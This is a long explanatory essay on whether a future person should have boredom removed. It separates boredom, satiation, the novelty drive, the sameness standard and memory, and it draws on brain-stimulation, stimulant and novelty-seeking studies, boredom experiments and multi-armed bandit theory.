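# Removing Boredom or Keeping the Human Drive for Novelty

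## Boredom, novelty and the idea of redesigning a mind

Boredom is the unpleasant state of wanting to be engaged but not being engaged by what one is doing. People have never had much control over how easily they get bored, and some philosophers ask what they should do if they had it. Suppose a woman may live for several thousand years. Her favourite day is a swim in a cold lake, then lunch with two old friends, then a string quartet. A doctor offers to change her brain so that she never tires of that day. She could repeat it ten thousand times and enjoy the last swim as much as the first. Should she accept?

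People use "boredom" for several things that might go wrong if she repeated the day without the change. She might sit restless at the lunch table, wishing for something to hold her attention, which is boredom in the strict sense. She might instead feel no restlessness but enjoy the quartet less at its fortieth hearing. This fall in enjoyment with repetition is called satiation. A fourth pancake, for example, gives less pleasure than the first, even to someone who isn't bored. Or she might enjoy everything as much as ever and still want to find out what lies across the lake. That would be her novelty drive, the motivation to seek new experiences, knowledge or activities. People act on it when they walk home from work by an unfamiliar street despite having no complaint about the usual one. The doctor might remove any one of these and leave the others in place, so the promise that the day will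 never pall leaves unclear what the doctor would alter.

Much also depends on why the woman values new experiences. An umbrella has instrumental value because people want it to keep them dry. A friend's company has terminal value for most people, who would want it even if nothing further came of it. Novelty could have either kind of value. A diner who tries new restaurants only to find the best one has no reason to continue once she is sure she has found it. If the woman sees novelty that way, she loses nothing from the change, provided that her favourite day really is the best she can get. But a diner who enjoys discovery itself would lose something even if every later meal were perfect.

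In philosophy, hedonism is the view that how well a life goes depends only on how pleasant or unpleasant its experiences are. Suppose two men spend equally pleasant evenings with friends, but one man's friends secretly despise him. If he never finds out and their contempt never affects what he feels, a hedonist must count the two evenings as equally good for the men who had them. Many people find that hard to accept. A hedonist who considers only the woman's own good would judge the doctor's offer by comparing the pleasantness of the repeated days with that of the varied life she would otherwise lead. Someone who rejects hedonism could agree about how pleasant each life would be and still advise her to refuse.

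Critics of such changes often compare them to wireheading, which means producing reward or pleasure directly, without the things it normally tracks, such as food, company or success. A small-scale example would be a student taking a pill that produces the glow of having passed an exam, without sitting one. The word comes from science fiction, but it refers to a real technique, stimulating the brain through an implanted wire.

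### The rats at the lever

In 1953 the psychologist James Olds went to McGill University to work in Donald Hebb's laboratory. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) reprints his account of what happened there. Olds wanted to know whether an animal would seek or avoid a weak current in a region of the midbrain that controls sleep. In one rat the electrode missed its target. Whenever this rat walked into corner A of a large box, the experimenter sent a mild current into its brain, and the rat kept going back to that corner.

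Olds at first attributed the effect to curiosity, but two further observations changed his mind. He could steer the rat to almost any spot in the box by giving it a pulse of current for each step. He then deprived it of food for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms. The rat received the current halfway down the right arm. It learned to go there, stopped every time, and never went on to the food. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, a review of later research, X-ray images suggested that the electrode's tip lay in or near the septal area, just above the hypothalamus, but nobody definitively verified its position.

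Olds and Peter Milner, a graduate student in the same laboratory, then gave rats control of the current and reported the results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954). According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, a rat had three hours with a lever that switched on the current, then thirty minutes with the same lever disconnected. The experimenters noted for each half-minute whether the rat had pressed at least once. They counted the stimulated place in the brain as rewarding if the rat pressed more with the current on than with it off, and as punishing if it pressed less. Stimulating many places made no difference.

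The first rat to use the lever took two to five minutes to learn what the lever did. After that, in Olds's account, it stimulated itself about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. A single pulse, given without a lever press, was enough to start it pressing again.

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) gives evidence that rats seek the current, rather than pressing a lever out of some compulsion or in a kind of seizure. Olds placed a pedal that delivered the current at the end of a maze. On the first run of the first day, the rats took more than 100 seconds on average to reach the pedal. By the first run of the fourth day they took 12, although they had not yet received any current that day. Rats also crossed a grid that shocked their feet to reach the next pedal, and they tolerated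 far more pain for the current than hungry rats did for food. One animal pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

The 1958 article's most useful finding on boredom is that whether a rat tired of the reward depended on where the electrode was placed. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing the pedal for as long as their strength lasted, while those with electrodes in the telencephalon, farther forward in the brain, slowed down. One of the latter pressed 1,000 times in an hour when it had the pedal for an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had the pedal all day. Olds thought that this was genuine satiation. HedWeb's *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, an essay in favour of engineered well-being, claims that stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres never palls, which is too sweeping given Olds's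 results.

Counts of pedal presses measure how hard the rats would work for the stimulation, not what they felt. HedWeb acknowledges that some researchers think the dopamine system, on which much of this stimulation acts, produces more wanting than pleasure. If they are right, a rat might badly want the next pulse without having enjoyed the last one much. The experiments are good evidence that a current can take control of an animal's motivation, but much weaker evidence that it can produce endless bliss.

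Wireheading is only one kind of engineered happiness, though the rat at its lever has become the usual image of all of them and people sometimes use the word for every kind. A man with a naturally sunny temperament is more cheerful than his neighbours in good times and bad, yet his spirits still rise when a friend calls and sink when the friend falls ill. Pearce (1995), in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, mentions people of roughly this sort and proposes to go much further, using genetic engineering and nanotechnology to give everyone a level of well-being beyond anything now known. Differences between greater and lesser degrees of bliss would replace pain in guiding what people did. Pleasure in such a mind would still vary with what happened to it, so the plan does not fit the definition of wireheading, though it may have other faults.

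Pearce allows that some people might one day choose the electrode, and he calls that choice legitimate in utilitarian terms. But he describes it as "only one item taken from a very large menu" and complains that readers mistake it for his whole proposal because it is the easiest part to picture. He adds that raised dopamine tends to widen the range of activities an animal finds worth pursuing. The rat with the wire, by contrast, had narrowed its interests to one. The woman at the lake is harder to classify. Her friends and her music would really be there, but her delight in them would no longer depend on how often she had encountered them.

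### A supposition about technology

No doctor can make this offer today. The debate assumes what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls technological maturity. His book *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks the reader to suppose that people have safely developed superintelligence (machine intelligence far beyond the human level), govern it well, and make good use of the enormous wealth it brings. Nobody then needs to work, and human nature becomes "entirely malleable". *New Book Summary*, a digest of the book, explains technological maturity as control over nature close to the maximum possible. It may include what Bostrom calls autopotency, the ability to modify oneself and one's own internal states. Some limits, including physical ones, would remain.

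Hammerton's (2024) review of Bostrom's book, *Deep Utopia*, illustrates the precision Bostrom has in mind with the example of brain editing that puts knowledge and skills straight into a mind, making study pointless. Similar editing would let the doctor remove the woman's restlessness without changing her memory, affections or judgement. The other half of the assumption is that everyone has enough to live on however they spend their time, so contentment would not lead to starvation or failed harvests.

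These conditions remove the practical reasons for keeping boredom. In the world as it is, a person who could not be bored might stay for decades in a job that taught her nothing, or overlook a better life close at hand. Those risks would be good reasons to turn the doctor down. Once machines can do whatever boredom used to do for people, the only question left is whether her life would still lack something without it, that is, whether boredom has terminal value. In a passage that Hammerton quotes, Bostrom compares the method to a "philosophical particle accelerator" because it creates extreme conditions in order to study the basic constituents of human values.

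Technological maturity is in this sense a supposition for testing values, and nobody has to believe that it will happen. If neuroscientists proved tomorrow that no one could ever edit a brain so finely, the woman's choice would become impossible in practice, but the question of whether she ought to accept would be unchanged. Pearce does make a prediction about the real future, that people will eliminate suffering over the next thousand years or so. Bostrom gives a practical reason for his inquiry as well as the philosophical one, which is that civilisation seems to be nearing a point where it must choose what kind of future it wants. Hammerton considers both of Bostrom's reasons excellent but regrets that the book never returns to them, and he expects many readers to finish it unconvinced that the problem deserves so much attention. Those readers may be right about priorities, but that would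 not make any argument about boredom better or worse.

If minds can be redesigned, boredom is no longer a practical problem, because anyone who dislikes it can have it removed. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* makes a similar point about Bostrom's utopia, whose inhabitants could feel as much happiness and meaning as they wanted. The remaining worry is that their feelings might be "objectively wrong and contemptible". The dispute is about this worry and whether it is a reason to keep boredom.

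### The two views

On one view the woman should accept, because a mind that never tires of a good thing can stay in the best state available to it for its whole life. Boredom is a discomfort that helped her ancestors survive and reproduce, and she can do without it.

On the opposing view, she should refuse, because the search for new things is part of what makes a life worth having, beyond any pleasure it brings. A civilisation that accepted the same offer for all its members would lose most of the value of its future, much as if it had wired itself to Olds's lever.

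The case for removing boredom owes most to Pearce. He wrote *The Hedonistic Imperative* in 1995, except for its replies to objections, which are later. He hopes to live a great variety of happy lives himself, though, rather than repeat a single day. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, made the case for keeping boredom in two essays from January 2009. He published "In Praise of Boredom" on the 18th, according to MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom*, and "Value is Fragile" on the 29th. The thesis of the second essay, according to the summary reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] Value is Fragile*, is that a future that kept every human value but one could still turn out dull, pointless or empty. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers, among other questions, whether a life can be dull even if the person living it is never bored. Hammerton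 describes the book as open-ended and says it hedges on several of its main questions.

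## Five different changes that "removing boredom" could mean

The doctor's promise to the woman could cover at least five different changes:

- She loses the unpleasant feeling of boredom.
- She loses satiation, so repetition no longer dulls her enjoyment.
- She loses her novelty drive.
- Her sameness standard changes. This is the rule by which her mind counts two experiences as the same or as different, and under the new rule two swims that she would now call identical strike her as different.
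- She loses her memory of earlier repetitions, so that each swim seems to be her first.

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky describes boredom as "our desire not to do 'the same thing' over and over and over again". A person could have this desire without ever feeling restless. He then imagines two minds that have gone wrong. One has no objection to repetition and replays a single excellent experience forever. The other feels that its experiences are incredibly novel when they aren't. Neither mind is bored, but the first lacks a desire and the second has a false belief, and a doctor would have to make quite different changes to produce each one.

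### The lake and the hills

A simple numerical example distinguishes the five changes. In this example, the lake day (activity A) gives the woman 10 units of enjoyment when she comes to it fresh, and a day's walking in the hills (activity B) gives her 8. Her enjoyment of an activity halves with each consecutive day she repeats it, and one day off restores it in full. Real enjoyment is less regular, but a more realistic rule would make the same points and take longer to explain.

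If she goes to the lake every day, she gets 10 units, then 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on. Her total never reaches 20, so her daily average falls towards 0. If she alternates between the lake and the hills, she comes to each fresh and averages 9. No other schedule beats this in the long run, because any two consecutive days give her at most 18 if she changes activity and at most 15 if she doesn't. Over 100 days, alternating gives her 900 units and the lake alone gives her just under 20.

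| What the doctor changes | What she does | Average enjoyment per day | Does each lake day seem new to her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Alternates | 9 | No |
| Only the unpleasant feeling | Alternates if something else prompts her, otherwise stays at the lake | 9, or falling towards 0 | No |
| Satiation | Can go to the lake every day | 10 | No |
| Only the desire for novelty | Alternates | 9 | No |
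| The sameness standard | Can go to the lake every day | 10 | Yes |
| Memory of repetitions | Can go to the lake every day | 10 | Yes |

Removing only the unpleasant feeling has the least predictable result. On her second day at the lake she gets 5 units, when the hills would give her 8. Boredom might have made her go to the hills. Without it, she may stay at the lake and not mind that she is enjoying it less. Or she may still go, because she remembers that she likes the hills or because a friend invites her. Her average enjoyment depends largely on how often something like this happens. If the friend comes only every tenth day, she averages about 2.8 units a day. A doctor who intends to remove only the feeling should therefore find out what else would prompt her to change activities.

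Removing satiation lets her have 10 units every day, one more than she gets by alternating. How much she gains depends on what else she enjoys. If she had a second activity worth 10, she could already average 10 by switching between the two, and the operation would add nothing. If the hills were worth only 2, alternating would give her 6, and the operation would add 4. So people with one great pleasure and little else gain the most. The operation doesn't change her drive for novelty, so she might get her 10 units a day and still want to go somewhere new. The units measure only enjoyment, so only a hedonist could use them alone to decide whether she should go.

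A woman who has lost only the desire for novelty still has good reason to alternate. She goes to the hills because a second day at the lake would give her 5, and she returns because a day away restores the lake's full value. Both activities are old favourites, so she gets variety without novelty. The operation leaves her worse off only if there is a better activity she hasn't tried. If kayaking to the far shore would give her 12, she could average 11 by alternating it with the lake day, but she may never find that out unless somebody persuades her to try it.

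A neighbour who watched the woman go down to the lake every morning couldn't tell whether the doctor had removed her satiation, altered her sameness standard or erased her memory. The woman herself could tell only if somebody explained what had happened. If her satiation was removed, she knows that she has swum there 400 times and loves it anyway. If her memory was erased, she mistakenly believes that she is seeing the lake for the first time. If her standard was altered, she may remember all 400 swims and be right that the ripples are different today, but that difference is now enough to make the swim a new experience for her. Her sense of newness is true by her new standard and false by her old one, so whether she is mistaken depends on whether one standard can be more correct than another.

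The table also assumes that her enjoyment falls because her mind registers the repetition. Sometimes the cause is physical. A man who forgets his first three pancakes is still full when the fourth arrives. If the lake day became less enjoyable for a physical reason, erasing her memory would do great harm. She would get 5 units on the second day without knowing why. Each morning she would choose the lake again because she couldn't remember being disappointed, and her average would sink towards 0.

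### Drugs that make dull work interesting

None of the experiments closest to these changes abolished boredom, but several altered people's interest in a task, or an animal's appetite for new things, by acting on the brain.

The nearest counterpart to removing the unpleasant feeling is a stimulant. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin and prescribed for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), slows the removal of dopamine, a signalling chemical in the brain that plays a part in motivation. Volkow, Wang and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence That Methylphenidate Enhances the Saliency of a Mathematical Task*, tested it on 16 healthy adults, who took either 20 mg of the drug or a placebo before each of two tasks. In one task they solved mathematical problems for money, earning about 50 dollars a session. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everybody got about 80% right. In the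 other task they looked at pictures of scenery and earned nothing.

Fifteen minutes into the mathematics, the participants rated it on scales from 1 to 10. Their average rating for "interesting" was 6.9 on the placebo and 8.9 on the drug, and for "exciting" it rose from 6.9 to 8.6. The rating for "boring" fell from 2.8 to 1.9, but that difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.29). So the experiment gives fair evidence that the drug made the sums more interesting, but no firm evidence that it made them less boring. There was little boredom to remove, since the participants gave the paid sums a low rating for "boring" even without the drug.

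In the brain scans, Volkow's team could detect a rise in dopamine only when people took the drug and did the mathematics. They found no measurable rise when people took the drug and viewed the scenery, or when they took the placebo and did the mathematics. People whose dopamine rose more also tended to report a larger increase in interest (a correlation of 0.67). Volkow and colleagues infer that the drug amplifies a small dopamine response to the task. If they are right, methylphenidate can make a task more interesting only if the task already provokes some response in the person.

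They acknowledge that the drug may have made the money, rather than the sums, more attractive. The order of the sessions is also a problem. To reduce the number of needles, the researchers always gave the drug in the second session of the day. Each participant therefore did the sums on the placebo as the first task of one day, and on the drug on another day, two hours after starting a session of scenery pictures. Mathematics may well look more interesting to someone who has already sat through the scenery. The researchers correctly point out that the order can't explain why dopamine rose with the sums and not with the pictures, but it could still explain the ratings.

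A much larger study had results consistent with the ratings. In *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025) analysed brain scans of 5,795 children aged 8 to 11, of whom 337 had taken a stimulant that morning. The two groups differed in networks associated with wakefulness and the anticipation of reward, but not significantly in those that direct attention. Parents had decided which children took the drugs, so the researchers checked the result by scanning five healthy adults with and without 40 mg of methylphenidate, for about three hours each in total, and found the same main changes.

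Kay and colleagues suggest that stimulants make mundane tasks such as mathematics homework seem more rewarding, so people are less inclined to leave them for something else. They did not test this hypothesis. If it is correct, the drug would help a pupil through homework that she has good reason to finish, but it might also keep the woman at the lake for a day worth 5 when she could spend a day worth 8 in the hills.

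Raising everyone's dopamine would not affect everyone alike. In *Neural basis for individual differences in the attention-enhancing effects of methylphenidate*, Manza, Tomasi and colleagues (2025) gave healthy adults 60 mg of methylphenidate and found that the size of the rise in dopamine did not predict who benefited. The ratio between two types of dopamine receptor, measured beforehand, was a better predictor. They measured attention and brain function rather than interest, so their result doesn't contradict the correlation from 2004, but it makes a simple account of dopamine's effects less likely.

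None of this work tests satiation. Fifteen minutes of sums is too short to show whether a person on methylphenidate would still find them interesting in the fortieth week. The closest thing to a reward without satiation is still the electrical brain stimulation that Olds's rats worked for, and even that lost its appeal at some electrode sites. It also doesn't give doctors a way to keep someone from tiring of a particular experience, such as listening to a string quartet.

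### Turning the search for novelty up and down

The evidence on the novelty drive is better, partly because researchers can watch an animal look for new things without asking how it feels. People and animals seek novelty even when it brings them nothing else. *Stimulus Novelty Energizes Actions in the Absence of Explicit Reward* found that people responded faster after seeing a new image than after seeing a familiar one, even though the researchers offered no reward.

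Ogasawara, Sogukpinar and colleagues (2022), in *A primate temporal cortex–zona incerta pathway for novelty seeking*, found the same appetite in monkeys and then reduced it. They trained four monkeys with familiar patterns on a screen. When a monkey looked at certain patterns, one it had never seen replaced them, while looking at the others brought up another familiar pattern. The monkey received the same juice at the same time wherever it looked. All four monkeys still moved their eyes faster towards the patterns that led to something new. The researchers also let three of them choose between the two kinds of pattern, and all three preferred the kind that led to novelty.

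The researchers then tested the zona incerta, a small region deep in the brain where they had found many neurons that became more active just before a monkey looked towards a new pattern. In 11 sessions with two monkeys, they injected the region with a drug that temporarily silences neurons. The monkeys' bias towards novelty shrank when the pattern appeared on the side opposite the injection (p = 0.0049), but the change on the same side was not significant (p = 0.12). This helps to rule out drowsiness or a general loss of interest, which should have changed the bias on both sides. In 17 sham sessions, the bias did not change significantly on either side.

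Their recordings also suggest that a doctor might be able to change the desire for novelty without changing the response to reward. Of the 32 cells they took to be dopamine neurons, 14 fired more for unexpected juice than for a signal that no juice was coming, but only one fired more for new patterns than for familiar ones. If the same separation exists in people, a woman could lose her wish to explore but still enjoy her lunch as much as before. But the monkeys were only glancing at patterns, the silencing was temporary, and nobody knows whether the silencing changed how bored they felt.

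Researchers have used a more direct method to increase and reduce this appetite in animals. According to the review *Seeking motivation and reward*, they activated and deactivated a circuit that runs from the prefrontal cortex through the zona incerta to the midbrain. Activating it increased the stronger form of information seeking and deactivating it reduced that form, but neither changed a weaker form.

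In people, the nearest counterpart to a reduced novelty drive comes from Parkinson's disease, which destroys cells that produce dopamine. Several studies have found that patients score lower than healthy people on novelty-seeking questionnaires. *Reward-learning and the novelty-seeking personality* (Bódi, Kéri and colleagues, 2009) studied young patients, some of whom had never taken medication. According to *Individual differences in approach-avoidance aptitude* (Costa and Caltagirone, 2015), the study included 48 patients and 20 healthy people, and the untreated patients had lower novelty-seeking scores than the healthy group. After 12 weeks on pramipexole or ropinirole, drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors, their scores were indistinguishable from those of the healthy group.

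The evidence is mixed on whether this is a novelty drive that doctors can restore with a pill. In a study of nine patients described by Costa and Caltagirone, Menza and colleagues found that higher novelty-seeking scores went with greater uptake of a dopamine tracer in part of the brain. Kaasinen and colleagues scanned 47 patients and found no such relation. The scores also come from questionnaires in which patients judge their own character, and the trait measured includes avoiding frustration as well as exploring new things.

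The drugs also have many other effects. The patients in *Reward-learning and the novelty-seeking personality* became more responsive to reward and less responsive to punishment, which the researchers think may help explain why some people develop impulse control disorders on such drugs. In *Dopamine Agonist Increases Risk Taking but Blunts Reward-Related Brain Activity*, Riba, Krämer and colleagues (2008) gave pramipexole to healthy volunteers, who then made riskier choices in a lottery. These effects may explain why dopamine drugs can raise novelty-seeking scores even though the monkeys' dopamine neurons mostly did not respond to novelty. New patterns never brought the monkeys extra juice, whereas a patient may try new things because he has become more hopeful that they will be rewarding.

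Parkinson's disease is also a poor guide to what the woman would be like without her novelty drive. Patients have trouble moving, and many are depressed or apathetic, so one who stays at home may be doing so for reasons other than a lack of curiosity.

### Sameness and memory

The most useful material on the sameness standard is still a set of thought experiments. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky observes that people don't tire of breathing, although they repeat the same motion for decades. They would tire of playing one level of a video game forever, even if the pixels were a slightly different colour each time. He then imagines aliens for whom the change of colour is enough to make the level feel new. They could play it forever without getting bored, while a human visitor would see them doing the same thing over and over.

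The standard could also move the other way, so that more experiences count as the same. Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess program that enjoys its games because each one seems different, until it can watch its own code running. It then sees the same routine sorting the same kinds of moves in every game, and the games all seem the same. He says he has a small, unreasonable fear that this could happen to him. In the example of the lake and the hills, the woman would count both days as the same thing. She would get 10 at the lake, 4 in the hills, 2.5 at the lake and then 1 in the hills, so alternating would no longer protect her.

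Yudkowsky suggests that an activity stops being new when it no longer teaches a person any insight. Readers who commented on the essay doubted that people work this way. One pointed out that some people happily play the racing game *Mario Kart* thousands of times, while others must have the latest *Final Fantasy*. Another asked whether a musician who has spent a lifetime analyzing a Bach partita loses interest in it. These anecdotes have more than one explanation. The musician may hear differences between performances that most listeners would miss, or he may hear none and love the piece anyway. An observer could not tell whether he has a very fine standard for sameness or does not satiate.

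The standard might be found in the temporal cortex, in an area involved in recognising and remembering objects. Ogasawara's team found neurons there that responded differently to new and familiar patterns, and did so earlier than neurons in the zona incerta. Changing them might therefore alter what a monkey counts as new, whereas silencing the zona incerta altered how keenly it went after new things. This is a guess, because the researchers recorded from the temporal cortex neurons but did not silence them.

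Forgetting is the most familiar of the five changes. Someone who can't remember who committed the murder can enjoy a detective novel a second time. The extreme case is dense amnesia, in which brain damage leaves a person unable to form lasting memories of new events. It is a bad model for the doctor's operation because it erases the memory of everything that happens, not just the repetitions. The doctor would have to erase only the woman's memories of her earlier lake days.

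Even with perfect precision, she might still suffer a serious loss, because the two friends are part of the day. She would know them from before the operation, but she would forget whatever they told her at lunch by the next lunch, while they would remember it. Yudkowsky sees a similar loss in his own case. If understanding his own mind ever made everything boring, he could have that knowledge removed along with all the memories that led up to it, but he thinks this would more or less destroy him as the person he is.

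## What boredom is for, and whether a perfect decision-maker would need it

Many psychologists think boredom makes people stop what they are doing and look for something better. Danckert (2019), in *Boredom*, explains that every animal must balance exploitation, which means using the best option it already knows, with exploration, which means trying options of unknown worth. A bear may miss better bushes over the ridge if it eats from one bush all summer, but it will eat very little if it never stops looking. Danckert suggests that boredom may be the signal to switch from exploiting to exploring.

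This account would explain why boredom is unpleasant. Hunger drives the bear away from an empty bush, but at a full bush the bear is comfortable and would leave only because of some other discomfort. The account also predicts that people should be most bored when an activity has nothing left to teach them, and that bored people should explore more. Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, tested both predictions on students at Princeton University.

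### Guessing the next number

In one experiment, 25 students guessed the next number, between 0 and 100, that a computer would produce, and earned more points the closer they came. Each student played 24 games of 30 guesses. In the learnable games, the computer drew its numbers from a bell curve with a fixed centre, so a student who worked out the centre could guess better. In the random games, every number was equally likely and practice didn't help. In the give-away games, the computer showed the number before the student guessed it. After every fourth guess, the students moved a slider to show how bored they were.

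*Information Sampling, Learning and Exploration* (Geana, 2015), a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiments, reports average boredom ratings of 80 for the give-away games, which students couldn't lose, 63 for the random games and 41 for the learnable ones. The overall difference was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01), though Geana notes that the middle position of the random games was not statistically significant. Ratings for random games were closer to those for learnable games early on and closer to those for give-away games by the end, probably because students needed several guesses to find out that there was no pattern.

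Geana and colleagues also found that students were less bored in games where the size of their errors changed more from guess to guess, which was the study's measure of learning. They report that this measure accounted for 26% of the variation in boredom, whereas the thesis gives 58%. For both figures, they first grouped similar games and averaged the ratings, which usually makes a relation look stronger than it is across individual games.

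Another 20 students played the same games for money and could leave a game whenever they liked. Each game could last up to 100 guesses, and the session took about fifty minutes however many games they played. To earn the most, a student had to leave every learnable or random game at once and play each give-away game to the end. Instead, the students stayed longest in the learnable games, and nobody finished a game of any type. Leaving the give-away games early lost them about one or two dollars each, according to Geana. That is a small price for relief from a dull game, but Geana also mentions a pilot study that offered people up to 40 dollars for a monotonous task with nothing to learn. They still quit earlier than they would have if they had cared only about the money.

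In the remaining experiment, 40 students spent twenty minutes choosing between pairs of imaginary slot machines. Before each free choice they had seen three payouts from one machine and only one from the other, so the researchers counted choosing the less familiar machine as exploring. The students knew that afterwards they would watch an entertaining video, count the words in an article about mathematical typography, or do a task of intermediate interest. Those who expected the video rated the slot machines as more boring than those who expected to count words. They were all playing the same game, so their boredom depended partly on what else they could look forward to.

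The students who reported more boredom also explored more in games that gave them six free choices (p = 0.02), but the relation was not significant in games with only one (p = 0.17). The account predicts this difference, since a discovery made on the last turn can't be used.

### What boredom ratings cannot show

The number-guessing experiment is fairly good evidence that people get bored when they have nothing to learn, because the researchers controlled how much there was to learn. But the give-away games also required no skill and offered no suspense, so a student might have been bored because she had nothing to do rather than nothing to learn. Geana acknowledges that the games demanded different kinds of effort and that the design could not separate them.

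The evidence that boredom leads to exploration is weaker. A student who had slept badly might have found the slot machines dull and also pressed the buttons carelessly, without either causing the other. The more bored students did choose more randomly and also showed a stronger preference for the unfamiliar machine, but only the preference looks like a search for information. The experiment in which students could leave their games doesn't settle the matter, because nobody asked them how bored they were. Some of its reported statistics are also puzzling. The researchers say 20 students took part, but one of their tests has 23 degrees of freedom, which implies 24.

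To find out whether boredom causes exploration, researchers would have to change how bored people felt while keeping everything else the same, including how much there was to learn. This is close to what the doctor proposes to do to the woman. If she lost the feeling and kept visiting new places as often as before, boredom could not have been the cause of her visits.

Danckert describes people who get bored easily as having trouble both starting new activities and concentrating once they have begun. A bored teenager, for example, may spend an afternoon rejecting ideas without trying any of them. This is a problem for the account, because if boredom simply made people explore, those who get bored easily should explore the most. Danckert still thinks boredom is useful, and he may be right, since a signal can be useful even if some people don't know how to act on it. Danckert and Gopal reviewed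 the related idea that both too little and too much information bore people, and found that researchers had done little to test it directly.

### The value of finding out

Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, turned the account into a mathematical model. An opportunity cost is what a person gives up by not doing something else. In their model, the total value of an action is its expected reward plus the value of the information it provides:

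total value = expected reward + value of information

One proposal is that boredom is how people experience the value of exploring when they are not exploring. On this view, boredom signals that something else may now have a higher total value than what they are doing.

In the model, the value of information is the product of gain and need. Gain is how much a discovery would improve the person's choice the next time she faced the same situation. Need is how often she can expect to face it again, with later occasions counting for less. A tourist on her last evening in Lisbon has little need to know which restaurant is best, while someone who has just moved there may use the knowledge every week. The model therefore predicts more exploration when people have more choices ahead of them, as the students did in the longer slot-machine games.

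Agrawal and colleagues built the model partly to explain the Princeton results, so its agreement with those results is not an independent test. Two of the four researchers, Jonathan Cohen and Nathaniel Daw, had also worked on those experiments. But the model makes the account more exact and distinguishes boredom from mental fatigue. They suggest that fatigue reflects the value of stopping to go over what one already knows, while boredom reflects the value of seeking out something new to learn.

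The decision-maker in the model needs only an estimate of how much each action is worth, including what might be learned from it, and doesn't have to feel anything. Agrawal and colleagues say that calculating the exact value of information is usually impossible in practice. Boredom may therefore be a rough substitute for a calculation that people can't do. A perfect decision-maker wouldn't need the substitute because it could do the calculation.

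### The multi-armed bandit

Mathematicians have used the multi-armed bandit problem to study how such a decision-maker should behave. In *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, Lai and Robbins (1985) describe an imaginary slot machine with several arms. Each arm pays out at random, but some pay more on average than others, and the player doesn't know which. The averages never change. On every turn she pulls one arm and sees only what that arm pays. She wants the largest total in the long run. Lai and Robbins add that the problem has a worthier use in medicine, where doctors must choose among treatments of unknown effectiveness for a long series of patients.

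If the player always pulls the arm that has done best so far, one unlucky payout may put her off the best arm permanently, but if she keeps trying all the arms equally, she wastes most of her turns. Robbins found a simple solution for two arms in 1952. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Herbert Robbins* (2024), his rule has the player pull the arm with the higher average so far, except on a sparse set of turns fixed in advance, when she must pull the arm she has tried less often. If she makes these checks on the square-numbered turns (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), she never stops checking, but the checks take up a shrinking share of her turns. She makes 100 in her first 10,000 turns (1%) and 1,000 in her first million (0.1%).

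Lai and Robbins worked out how few checks a player could get away with. They considered rules that do well in the long run whatever the arms turn out to pay, and they measured each rule by its regret. Ren and Zhang (2024), in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, define this as the amount by which the player's expected total falls short of what she would have earned by always pulling the best arm. Lai and Robbins proved that under any such rule, the number of times the player pulls an inferior arm in *n* turns must eventually reach about

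ln(*n*) / *I*

where ln is the natural logarithm and *I* measures how easily she can tell that arm's payouts from those of the best arm. They also found rules that need no more pulls than this in the long run.

If the woman no longer tires of either the lake or the hills, they can be treated as two arms. Suppose her enjoyment averages 10 for a lake day and 8 for a hill day, and each varies with the weather and her mood along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. For payouts of this kind, *I* is the square of the difference between the averages, divided by twice the square of the standard deviation. Here, *I* is 4 divided by 8, or 0.5. She would need about 14 days in the hills out of her first 1,000 days, and about 28 out of her first million, so the share of her days spent on the worse option falls from about 1.4% to about 0.003%. These figures are a rough guide, because the formula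 is exact only in the very long run.

The rules that achieve this don't rely on discomfort. In one version, the player calculates an optimistic estimate for each arm, the highest average that its payouts so far leave reasonably plausible, and pulls the arm with the highest estimate. If she has tried an arm only a few times, its estimate is well above the average she has seen, but after thousands of tries the two are nearly equal. The estimates for neglected arms also rise slowly as the game goes on, so she eventually goes back to them. She needs only a record of past payouts and some arithmetic to do this, whereas a person might need boredom to make her reconsider the hills.

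### When a day of exploring is worth it

To keep the decision simple, suppose that one trial is enough to reveal what an activity is worth. The doctor has removed the woman's satiation, so the lake gives her 10 units every day. If she tried something new tomorrow, she would get only 4 units that day because she would be a beginner, but she might discover an activity worth 11 units a day from then on.

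The trial costs her 6 units, the difference between 10 and 4. If it succeeds, she gains 1 unit on every remaining day of her life. On average, then, the trial is worth making if

chance of success × remaining days > 6

| Chance that the trial succeeds | Days she must have left |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 60 |
| 1 in 100 | 600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 60,000 (about 164 years) |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6,000,000 (about 16,400 years) |

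This is the same sum as in Agrawal and colleagues' model, provided she counts every future day equally. With a chance of 1 in 100 and 600 days left, the trial has an expected reward of 4 and an information value of 6, for a total of 10, equal to the value of another day at the lake.

A woman who expects to live for 3,000 years should try any activity with a 1 in 100 chance of being better than her current one, until near the end of her life. Suppose there are only 300 such activities, and none could be worth more than 11. She would have about a 95% chance of finding a better one, and the search would take at most 300 days out of more than a million. She would then do the same thing every day for nearly 3,000 years. If each remaining activity had only a 1 in a million chance of being better, trying one would not be worthwhile, even with so long a life.

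The result depends on how good the undiscovered activity might be. If it could give her 20 units a day instead of 11, she would gain 10 a day by switching to it, and a chance of 1 in a million would be worth taking if she had about 1,640 years left. So a perfect decision-maker should keep exploring, even after finding something excellent, until what she might still discover, weighted by its probability, is worth less than what she gives up by looking. Someone who has no idea how good life could become may have reason to look for a very long time.

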